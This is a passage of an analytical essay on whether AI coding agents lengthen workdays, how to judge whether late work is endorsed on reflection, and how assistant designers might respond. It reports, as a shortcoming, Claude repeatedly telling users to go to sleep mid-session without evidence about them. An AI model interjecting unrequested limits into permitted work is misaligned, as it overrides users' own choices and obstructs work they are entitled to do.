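AI probably explains little of this. AI tools took up only 0.8% of working time in 2025, according to ActivTrak (2026), which is about four minutes a day. (An agent that runs in the background can matter more than the minutes people spend in its window, but few office workers had one in 2025.)

The same report finds a sharp rise in weekend work, with productive time on Saturdays increasing from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes "per worker". This is presumably an average over people who worked on a Saturday, since otherwise the whole workforce would be averaging half a working day every Saturday. Such an average can rise while total weekend work falls. If one employee works five hours on Saturdays and another works one, the average is three hours, and it rises to five when the second employee stops working Saturdays.

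ActivTrak's most dramatic figures come from comparing 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat by 145%, and no category of work took less time. ActivTrak concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads". Fortune repeated the figures in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026).

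These numbers are hard to take at face value. ActivTrak says every measured category grew by at least 27%. If those categories covered the whole day, growth of 27% would turn 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time into almost 8 hours 23 minutes. Yet across all employees, productive time rose by only 19 minutes in three years, while the share using AI rose from 53% to 80%. In the same list, time spent on collaboration rose by only 5%, although email and chat more than doubled. A more likely explanation is that many people start using AI when they change roles, join a project or get busier for some other reason. ActivTrak describes no comparison group that would separate such changes from the effect of AI.

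Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) gives the details of a different comparison, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, published on October 29. ActivTrak recorded 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. Workday spans averaged 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, depending on how much they used AI. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, over at least five sessions, and light users spent less than ten minutes.

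A gap of this size can arise without any effect of AI on anyone. Suppose a company has equal numbers of analysts, whose days span nine hours, and assistants, whose days span six. AI is more useful for the analysts' work, so 80% of them use it, compared with 40% of the assistants. The average span is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 6}{0.8 + 0.4} = 8.0 \text{ hours}$$

for users and

$$\frac{0.2 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 6}{0.2 + 0.6} = 6.75 \text{ hours}$$

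for non-users. Users' days are 75 minutes longer, though nobody's day has changed. This is selection bias, and ActivTrak's definitions make it worse. Someone who spends three hours a day at a computer has less opportunity to open an AI tool five times than someone who spends nine. The long day then produces the heavy use. The difference-in-differences in the study of the 2× company removes stable differences of this kind.

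The after-hours figures also suggest that AI users simply have longer days in general. Heavy users did 18 minutes more work a day outside scheduled hours than non-users, but such work made up almost the same share of their day, 32.3% compared with 31.9%. If those are shares of the workday span, heavy users' spans come to about 8.4 hours, 50 minutes longer than non-users'. Had AI added all of those 50 minutes in the evening, the share would be nearly 39%. (A third of the day outside scheduled hours is strikingly high even for non-users, so the schedules in the software may not match the hours people really keep.)

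A span of 8.4 hours is also the bottom of the range for AI users. Heavy users would then have shorter days than some lighter users, the opposite of what one would expect if each additional hour with AI lengthened the day. This inference depends on how ActivTrak calculated the shares, but the company's mid-year report, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), supports it. Altemus compared employees by how far they had built AI into their work. The 2,369 with the deepest use had average spans of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for the next group down. Altemus concluded that deep use of AI "drives shorter workdays", but in October the head of the same research team said AI "contributes to longer workdays".

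Neither conclusion follows from the data, because both come from comparing different people. People with the deepest use could be specialists whose days are shorter for other reasons. The company's measurements also seem to change from one release to the next. The year before, ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were only 8 minutes longer than non-users', while the gap in October was 48 to 90 minutes. Agents became much more common in between, but a jump that large could just as easily come from a different sample or a different definition of a user.

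ActivTrak has a commercial interest in these results because it sells tools that measure the effect of AI on a workforce. Managers are more likely to buy those tools if they worry that they don't know what AI is doing. Both alarming and encouraging findings can raise that worry, so ActivTrak doesn't necessarily have a stake in finding long days.

The most useful part of the October release may be its data on work intensity. Heavy users switched between applications 15% more often than non-users, and they worked without interruption for an average of 38 minutes at a time, compared with 48 for light users. Selection affects these figures too, since jobs that involve many applications might also suit AI. But the figures fit the accounts of developers who move between several agents, and extra timestamps do not inflate them as they do the measured length of a day.

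### Which conflicts are real

| Study | Comparison | Tools | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations | ChatGPT and similar chatbots | 2022–2023 | Working hours in diaries | 3.75 hours a week more at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users, before and after | Chatbots | To December 2024 | Recorded hours | No average effect above 2% |
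| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Developers before and after adoption, with colleagues as controls | Cursor and Claude Code | January 2024–April 2026 | Logged span | 20 to 38 minutes longer at adoption, at most |
| Multitudes, in Scientific American | Developers before and after their employer introduced AI | AI coding tools | 15 months, to 2025 | After-hours commits | 19.6% more |
| ActivTrak, March | All employees over time | Mostly chatbots | 2023–2025 | Workday span | 9 minutes shorter |
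| Altemus | Deepest users and the next group | AI tools of all kinds | October 2025–June 2026 | Workday span | 19 minutes shorter for the deepest users |
| ActivTrak, October | Users and non-users | AI tools of all kinds | April–September 2026 | Workday span | 48 to 90 minutes longer for users |

Some of these results only appear to conflict. The average workday in ActivTrak's data can get shorter while AI users have longer days than their colleagues, because the first figure is a change over time for the whole workforce and the second is a comparison of two groups within it. The Danish payroll records and the off-hours activity at the 2× company are also compatible, because a salaried developer could start an agent at ten at night without any change in recorded hours.

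The American diaries show an increase in hours of almost 11%, while the Danish payroll records show an effect of at most 2%. Unpaid work and stronger Danish unions could explain part of this difference, but for the American estimate to be right, ChatGPT users would still need to have added an implausible number of hours within a year. The Danish study deserves more weight on how chatbots affect paid hours because it identifies actual users and follows them for two years.

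The American diaries and the Korean survey both try to measure hours actually worked, including unpaid ones. The diaries point to longer hours, but recent users of generative AI in the Korean survey reported working 3.8% less. The Korean workers had to estimate AI's effect themselves, and the American result relies on occupations that may have changed for other reasons. The Copilot experiment used random assignment, which would avoid both problems, but it didn't record total hours.

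ActivTrak's two conclusions about its heaviest users also conflict, and its published figures are too inconsistent to show which is right.

The studies of agents agree more than those of chatbots do. Developers at the 2× company and in the Multitudes report produced more and did somewhat more of their work at unusual times, but neither study found that total hours fell or rose much. Both studies rely on records of coding activity, and no study in the table has complete time diaries from people before and after they started working with agents, so a change of two or three hours a week in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

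## Whether people endorse the extra work on reflection

A log can show that a developer started an agent at ten at night, but not whether they were glad of it the next morning. Longer hours are a harm only if people don't want them, if somebody imposes them, or if they damage health or relationships. Some people who build late into the night may be doing what they would choose after thinking it over, in which case their late work is no more of a problem than an amateur violinist's practice.

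### Choice as evidence

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. A developer who could sleep, see friends or watch a film, but opens Claude Code instead, has shown that they prefer it, at least at that moment. The developer also knows things that an observer doesn't, such as how much they enjoy the project and how well they cope with little sleep. Anyone who says that working that evening was harmful needs a reason to overrule the developer's judgment.

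Many developers seem to think the extra work is worth it. *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) surveyed 305 people who use AI coding tools at least once a week. 61% said the rewards outweighed the toll, and only 25% wished they could cut back. Experienced developers may also work more deliberately than the comparison with slot machines suggests. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that they keep control of the work instead of trusting the AI and just enjoying the experience.

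*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues against inferring value from use with an everyday example, a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will put it somewhere else. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would have been fine, but the host can't tell the two cases apart from how much the guest ate.

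Developers, too, might not endorse extra work on reflection, given their reasons for using agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 80.3% said they used agents to complete tasks faster, and 50.2% hoped that agents would make development less mentally demanding. Neither reason is a wish to work longer, though some people want to finish one task faster so that they can start another.

### Wanting to want something else

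*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the best-known account of this kind of conflict. It distinguishes first-order desires, or desires to do something, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Someone who wants to send another prompt has a first-order desire, and if they also want to be free of that urge, they have a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on.

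Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain but acts on the craving instead. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and wouldn't want to lose it. The wanton addict also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one they act on. A developer working at midnight could resemble any of the three, and their activity log would look the same in each case.

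The willing addict also shows that people can endorse a desire they are unable to resist. A developer who loves working late has no reason to test whether they could stop, and may find out only when they have a child or a doctor tells them to sleep more.

Second-order desires are still desires, so it isn't obvious why they should have the final word. Someone may want to be the kind of person who ships a feature every night because colleagues admire such people. In later work, Frankfurt put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. The idea of reflective interests adds that the person should be calm and well informed. This rules out some bad judgements, but people can also calmly hold an ideal they took from others.

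### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the conflict as one between an impulsive and a reflective self. They designed the model for social media feeds, but it fits a session with an agent quite well if each prompt counts as one item in the feed.

After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise it is done and gains nothing more from the session. Until then each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and every item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The impulsive self wants another item with probability $p$, which the researchers call moreishness. Whenever it does, the person continues, whatever the reflective self prefers. The reflective self therefore gets $1/(1-q)$ items that it wants on average, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that it doesn't. This gives

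$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{reflective value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self foresees all this and starts a session only if it expects to gain from it. With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the numbers look like this:

| Tool | $q$ | $p$ | Prompts per session | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
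| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Useful for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows people send ten prompts per session, but the sessions are worth nothing to them in one case and 10 in the other. A company that records only session length can't tell which of the two tools it has built. If moreishness rises above 5/6, the reflective self stops opening the tool, and use drops from ten prompts to none. This may be why some very heavy users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. In the model the company wants its users to be happy, so the problem can arise without greed.

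Moreishness isn't always bad, though. An agent that answers in one minute instead of twenty is both more useful and harder to leave. If the value of each item rises with moreishness $p$, say $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$, reflective value is highest at $p = 0.5$, where people send six prompts and gain 6. Sessions are longest at a $p$ of about 0.9, where people send between 13 and 14 prompts and gain nothing.

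A cruder example counts whole sessions. A developer has three sessions with an agent in one evening. The impulsive self starts all three, but the reflective self values them at +3, +1 and −2. The first produces a working prototype, the second fixes its bugs, and the third lasts until two in the morning and spoils the next day. The third session increases use by half but reduces the evening's total value from +4 to +2.

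Three sessions are still better than none. The developer can truthfully say that the rewards outweigh the toll and still regret the third session, so the 61% in Spektor's survey may include many people with regrets. This developer would lose 2 points without the tool, but would gain 2 if only the last session were prevented.

### People who pay for limits

The best evidence for such gaps comes from research on smartphone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their screen time with an app installed on their phones. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and randomly assigned two treatments.

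The first was a bonus that paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The lasting reduction suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, most of which they couldn't override immediately. Allcott and colleagues paid nobody to use the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would forgo $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

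This is a problem for anyone who infers value from use, because setting a limit is also a choice. A person with no inner conflict would close the app when they'd had enough and would never pay to lose an option. Revealed preference therefore implies that many of these people didn't want some of their own use.

The three economists fitted a model to both treatments and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the effect of the limits, because in the model extra use today strengthens the habit and leads to more use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would reduce use by less. The participants were volunteers, but reweighting them to resemble the American population makes the estimate larger.

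In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it, as in the evening with three sessions.

### From social media to work

Weak self-control usually makes people work too *little*, because the effort comes now and the reward comes later, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 31% of the time people spend with agents is unwanted. In a simple version of the standard model, a person gives everything after tonight half its proper weight. If programming a dull feature by hand takes 2 points of effort tonight and brings 3 points of reward later, it feels like −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so they put it off, although it is worth −2 + 3 = +1.

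Agents make some of the reward for work come sooner. If a session gives 2 points of fun tonight and takes away 3 tomorrow, it is worth −1 overall. But to someone who gives tomorrow half the weight of tonight, it feels like 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so they start it. The weakness that makes people put off tedious work can therefore make them overdo work that has become exciting. Agents can also help people with weak self-control. When staff at the company in the Berkeley study revived tasks they had put off for months, some of them were probably doing what they had long meant to do.

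The two-selves model probably overstates what people lose by working too long, because in it the reflective self gains nothing from an activity once it is over. That is about right for watching dozens of videos in an evening, but a developer who meant to stop at ten and finishes a useful tool at eleven still has the tool the next day.

Employees' choices about limits on work would also be harder to interpret than the choices in the phone experiment. Few participants in that experiment needed Instagram for their jobs, so a limit mostly helped them control their own use. An employee may ask for a limit on evening work as protection from a manager, or refuse one because they are content with their hours or afraid of falling behind.

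No comparable experiment with agent users seems to exist, so the evidence comes from surveys and testimony. In Spektor's July 2026 survey, 43% of developers said they had kept coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop, and 32% said they had delayed or skipped sleep. At least 18% of the sample must have worked past a planned stop without wishing to cut back. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as being ten minutes from a solution.

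Developers also seem less inclined to cut back on AI coding than people are to cut back on their phones. About 40% of participants in the phone experiment wanted to reduce their smartphone use by more than a fifth, while 25% of the developers wanted to cut back on AI coding, though the questions and samples differed. Two thirds of the developers had limited their AI use in some way, but the most common limit was using AI only for certain tasks, which may have more to do with code quality than with sleep.

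These figures are rough. Coddy Tech, which published the survey, teaches people to code, and its questions about compulsion may have encouraged dramatic answers. The survey also covers all AI coding tools, not just agents, and doesn't show how often respondents worked past their bedtime before using them. LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents to LeadDev's own survey said they worked more hours, but they didn't necessarily object to the extra work.

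People may also need time away from work before they can judge whether they endorse the extra work. Struyf (2026) writes in *The AI chaos beast in your head* that he didn't notice he had been giving away his focus until his thoughts slowed down during two weeks of cycling.

### Is there a calm self to ask?

Struyf was calmer on his bicycle than at his desk, but that doesn't prove that he judged correctly on the bicycle. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hungry workers may have overrated the unhealthy snacks, or the full ones may have underrated them. Likewise, a developer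 might overrate the next feature at midnight or underrate it on holiday.

Infante and colleagues criticise what they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full information, full attention and complete self-control. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

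They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no correct way to weigh the two. If there isn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front. His choice then depends on the display too, and Joe has no hidden preference for anyone to recover. Similarly, whether a developer reads a novel or starts an agent in the evening may depend on which is closer to hand, and neither choice need be a mistake.

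Identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind does not help either. Infante and colleagues argue that this part probably evolved later, to support faster and older processes, so there is no reason to expect it to have complete and consistent preferences of its own. This counts against Kleinberg and colleagues, who simply treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

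The critics concede that a model with two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. By analogy, a developer who sets a ten o'clock limit every evening and breaks it every time has a real conflict, which we can see without a theory of hidden preferences. Frequently working late, without trying to stop, is much weaker evidence of such a conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by people's choices, without appealing to hidden preferences. They count $x$ as better for a person than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Suppose a developer would choose in the morning to stop work at 10 p.m., but at 10 p.m. chooses to work until midnight. The developer never works until 3 a.m. if they can stop earlier. Stopping at 10 p.m. and stopping at midnight then both rank above stopping at 3 a.m., but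 neither ranks above the other, because the developer chooses each in some situations.

This has the appeal of never overruling anyone's choices, but a single night of working until three is enough to remove the ranking. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, such as setting aside choices that people made when they couldn't take in information properly or carry out what they intended. If the developer stayed until three because the agent had wrongly reported that the task was almost done, it seems fair to ignore that night. Tiredness is harder to handle. If being tired at ten o'clock disqualifies the choice to work until midnight, the morning plan ranks higher, but somebody has to decide how much tiredness disqualifies a choice.

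*The econ within or the econ above* offers another reply, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A developer may want to be rested on Wednesday, know that working late on Tuesday prevents it, and intend to work late on Tuesday anyway. We can point out that these attitudes conflict without imagining a perfect reasoner inside the developer. But the conflict alone doesn't determine which attitude the developer should revise.

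Infante and colleagues suggest using people's opportunities as the standard instead of their preferences. By that standard, a developer needs a real chance to stop working as well as to continue, and nobody has to find out which the developer truly prefers.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know what users really want, but weaker against asking them. If a person says before an evening's work, the next morning and a month later that they want to stop at ten, that is about the best evidence there can be of what they want on reflection. If the three answers differ, there may be nothing more to discover about what they really want, and the decision is best left to them.

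### Three reasons for a late evening

Even a clear wish to work less can have different causes. Asking whether the person would want a limit only for themselves, and whether they would want the same limit for everyone, helps to separate these causes.

| Reason for working late | Limit for this person only | Same limit for everyone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-control | Welcome | Welcome, or no strong view | Limits that people set for themselves |
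| Pressure from an employer or rivals | Unwelcome, because it would cost them | Welcome | Lower targets, or rules for a whole team or industry |
| Endorsed enthusiasm | Unwelcome | Unwelcome | None, unless the hours do damage |

A remedy that doesn't fit the reason for the extra work can fail or make things worse. If an engineer with an impossible quota decides to stop work at ten o'clock, the quota stays the same and the engineer looks slow. A lower quota doesn't help someone who can't leave a personal project alone. Imposing a limit on an enthusiast takes away something they value.

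Pressure to produce more is probably common. Half of the developers in Spektor's survey said their employer now expected more output because of AI. Among senior developers, 62% said so, and 40% had given up sleep, the highest share of any group. Pressure may explain some of that lost sleep, though senior developers differ from junior ones in other ways. When people work longer to keep up with rivals, as in the law firms' rat race, even a free choice is poor evidence that they like the result. Allcott and colleagues describe the same problem on social media, where people who would prefer that a platform didn't exist still use it because everyone else does.

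It can be hard to tell ambition from compulsion. Spektor classed 41% of the developers as "hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use, such as losing track of time. Of this group, 29% credited AI with a raise, compared with 5% of the others. The long evenings may have been worthwhile for some of them, while the raise may be why others can't afford to stop.

Workers who are enthusiastic about the extra work deserve the benefit of the doubt, but their enthusiasm isn't conclusive. A worker can accept the effects of a short night for themselves, but not on behalf of a partner or the colleague who has to review the code. In Spektor's survey, 16% said their AI use had strained a relationship or friendship. Habit can also shape what workers want. Someone who has coded every night for six months may prefer it partly because their friends have stopped calling.

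Extra work that people chose to do can also become required, even if the work itself stays the same. An engineer might build internal tools for fun in the spring, and by autumn their manager might have made those tools part of the quarterly target.

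## What an assistant should do when a user keeps working

People who work late with agents may be enjoying themselves, struggling to stop or trying to meet a quota. The agent usually can't tell which, but it still has to respond to the next request. Suppose a developer tells her coding agent at 9 a.m. that she wants to stop work at 11 p.m. At 1 a.m., she has four agents running in parallel and asks for a fifth. Designers could have the agent respond in four ways.

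| Answer | What happens at 1 a.m. | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and say nothing | The fifth agent starts | Nobody reminds her of a plan she may still endorse |
| Follow limits she set earlier | The agent delays or queues the task, as strictly as she asked | The limit blocks work she has good reason to do |
| Raise the matter when there is evidence of harm | The agent mentions her plan once and starts the task | The evidence is wrong, or the comment annoys her |
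| Build products whose defaults protect time | Since eleven, results have been waiting for the morning, so she may already be in bed | The defaults suit someone else's schedule |

### Doing the task and saying nothing

The best argument for saying nothing is that the agent has very little information about the developer's situation. She may have slept all afternoon, a customer's website may be down, or she may have flown to another time zone. She is also allowed to change her plans, and an agent that holds her to what she wanted that morning is choosing between her earlier and current wishes without being asked to.

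Users also find it easier to confide in an agent that doesn't comment on their habits. Someone who expects such comments may stop telling the agent anything personal, which leaves it with even less information when something is seriously wrong.

An agent can affect how late people work without mentioning the time. If it ends each report by offering to add tests, tidy up the design and build a settings page, it gives the user three more tasks she didn't have to think of herself. A designer who doesn't want agents to influence how late people work should remove those offers too, at least once the user has said when she wants to finish.

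### Limits the user set earlier

In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could set time limits used them, and an agent could offer limits too. But her remark at nine only described a plan. "Don't start anything new for me after eleven" would have been an instruction, and it would conflict with her newer instruction at 1 a.m. If the agent always follows the newest instruction, a limit is useless, because she set it for the moments when she would want to cancel it.

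The simplest solution is for the assistant to ask her in the morning how strict the limit should be. She could choose a reminder, a twenty-minute delay or a block until seven. A delay seems best for most people, since it gives an impulse time to pass and still lets them work if they have a reason to. A delay would be harmful during an outage, so she could exempt certain projects, such as the live website.

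The developer can easily get around a limit inside one product by opening a rival company's agent in another window. The limits in the phone experiment, by contrast, covered several apps at once. Limits would probably work better in the computer's operating system or in an account that all her tools share.

### Speaking up, and the sleep reminders

A good colleague who saw her start a fifth agent at that hour would probably say something. Software can do this badly. In 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, kept telling people to go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of Reddit users had described the problem over several months. Claude told one of them to go back to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that Claude often did this at around 8:30 in the morning and suggested they continue the next morning. Some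 people found the reminders thoughtful, while others found them annoying.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" on X and hoped the company could fix it in future models. Anthropic had not replied when the article appeared, and the article's explanations are outsiders' guesses. Claude may have repeated a phrase that often follows late-night conversations in its training data. Hidden instructions may have encouraged the behaviour, or Claude may have said goodbye because the conversation was close to the maximum length it can take into account. Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought that both this and a deliberate wellbeing feature were unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it.

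The advice to sleep suits plenty of people who are typing at midnight, but Claude had no evidence about the particular person and sometimes didn't even know the time. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the user will regret continuing, $a$ the chance that she heeds a reminder if so, $B$ what she gains by stopping and $c$ what the interruption costs. Speaking up is worthwhile if

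$$p \times a \times B > c.$$

Suppose stopping gains her the equivalent of 90 minutes, the interruption costs two, and she heeds one reminder in five. The reminder is then worthwhile if $p$ is above 11%. Her plan to stop at eleven probably puts her well above that. If earlier false alarms have taught her to heed only one reminder in twenty, $p$ has to exceed 44%. By the third reminder of the night she may heed one in fifty, and then even certainty about her regret is not enough. At 8:30 in the morning $p$ is close to zero, so the first reminder is already a mistake. (The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out people who would have been glad to continue but stop anyway.)

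Reddit posts can't show how common the reminders were or what most people thought of them. The episode also isn't evidence against reminders based on something the user has said. At 1 a.m., the agent could start the fifth task, mention that she had planned to stop at eleven and offer to hold the results until morning. If she carries on, it should drop the subject. Stronger evidence, such as a remark that she has slept three hours since Tuesday or instructions that have begun to contradict each other, would justify saying more.

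### Defaults that protect time

Product designers can avoid most of these judgements by changing what happens before 1 a.m. An agent could deliver results in batches instead of one at a time, and keep quiet hours during which it works but sends nothing. At the end of each task, it could state what is finished without suggesting more work.

With five agents that each finish a task every 20 minutes, a user gets 15 notifications an hour. Hourly batches reduce that to one, but each agent then sits idle for 40 minutes of every hour unless she gives it three tasks at the start. Quiet hours can also leave agents idle. If they last until 8 a.m., an agent that needs approval at 11:05 p.m. waits almost nine hours. To avoid that, it would have to ask its likely questions earlier in the evening. The user will still lose some output, because nobody can foresee every question.

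Fixed hours would also suit some people badly. An agent that shut off at six would not have helped the Trip.com staff who caught up on work in the evening. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) gives a reason to let users choose. He analysed 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and scored each on seven qualities that should help people reflect, such as control over the pace. Excluding the pace score, systems that let users set the pace averaged 5.7 out of 12, and systems that set it themselves averaged 3.8. Persuasive technology and tools for working with AI scored lowest overall. Timed prompts lower a system's score because they fill idle moments, so a pop-up telling people to take a break would lower a product's score.

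These scores describe the designs, not their effects on users. Akhtar also picked the systems as good examples of their type, so they don't represent all software. Still, his conclusion that slowness is valuable only when people choose it fits what users wrote about the sleep reminders. A product could ask users for their preferred hours on the first day and follow them until told otherwise, so that even people who never open the settings have made a choice.

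### What the developers promise

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that cover this kind of case. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. In the January 2026 version, they want people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, though the document treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful.

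One of its examples is close to the 1 a.m. case. A user says that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. That leaves the decision to Claude. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and the sleep reminders are a good example of Claude falling short.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 because, it says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models have to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the five values in the new version apply directly to a user who keeps working. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "human agency" means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, and "care" includes attention to the circumstances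 of everyone affected. Constantin adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond after more information or calmer thought. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for instance, the model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect". But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under the Spec, memories of earlier conversations should also inform the model's behaviour without overriding the details of a request. This guidance suggests that the model should mention the eleven o'clock plan and then start the fifth agent.

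Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to have this problem, since leaving it until morning does almost no harm and most people know they write worse emails when they are furious. The developer's case seems harder because she may lose her train of thought if she stops, and she might be glad in the morning that she went on.

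In an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. On the same day, it introduced reminders in long sessions, with a question about whether it was a good time for a break and a button to keep chatting.

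Return visits are a better sign of value than session length, because in the two-selves model the reflective self has to expect some gain before it opens the tool. But the expected gain may be very small, and a daily habit also produces daily visits. The break reminders respond to long conversations, so they can miss a developer who is still at her desk at one in the morning, typing for two minutes an hour while five agents work.

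OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of this commitment depends largely on who decides whether an hour with an agent was beneficial. If the company judges by whether the user kept prompting, almost every hour will count as beneficial. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so if a model's behaviour conflicts with the document, the cause could be a failure of training and not a broken promise.

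### What the developers earn

Whether a company gains from the fifth agent depends on how the customer pays. Suppose the agent's run costs the company $1 in computing. If the customer pays by usage and is charged $3 for the tokens, the company earns $2. If she has a flat monthly subscription, the company loses $1 on the run, though it may recover the money if she later moves to a more expensive plan. So critics who assume that developers always profit when users work late are only partly right. The users who thought Anthropic was sending them to bed to save computing power were probably wrong, but a company does have that incentive when customers pay a flat fee.

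*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that usage-based pricing and retention targets both reward continued interaction, even when the user would be better off with less. Retention also matters when users pay by subscription, since those who rarely open the product may cancel. OpenAI publishes its weekly user count, and Anthropic reports the average hours people spend with Claude Code. A product team whose success depends on such numbers has a reason to keep the three suggestions at the end of every task, even if everyone on the team wants users to get enough sleep.

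The phone experiment allows a rough estimate of how much revenue a company would lose by taking its written values seriously. The limits in that experiment cut use by 16%. If a similar feature cut agent use by as much, a company that charges by usage would lose about 16% of its revenue from the people who turned it on. It might recover some of that later, because people are less likely to abandon a tool that doesn't keep them up. A company that makes its limits easy to find, and keeps them after seeing their effect on revenue, would give better evidence of its intentions than any document.

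### Training on later judgement

Defaults and limits don't change the model itself. In the usual method of training on human preferences, raters compare two responses from the same session, and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. Anderson and colleagues think this works when people can judge success at once, such as whether code runs, but fails for personal advice, where the most pleasant answer may leave someone worse off a month later. They also doubt that careful product design can compensate, because it would constantly have to counteract a model trained to give pleasing answers.

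Their main proposal is that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to use this mode and could pick a role for the assistant: a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks along with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any objection, and the user could overrule the objection. It would also watch for patterns such as disrupted sleep or work. If it noticed one, it could slow down, name the pattern, and ask whether the user wants a different mode.

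Anderson and colleagues say that immediate preference remains a reasonable target for coding and many other productivity tasks. That exception is too broad for agents. The developer can tell within minutes whether the fifth agent's code works, but she won't know until the next day whether it was worth staying up for. Training could use one signal for whether the code works and another for whether the evening was well spent.

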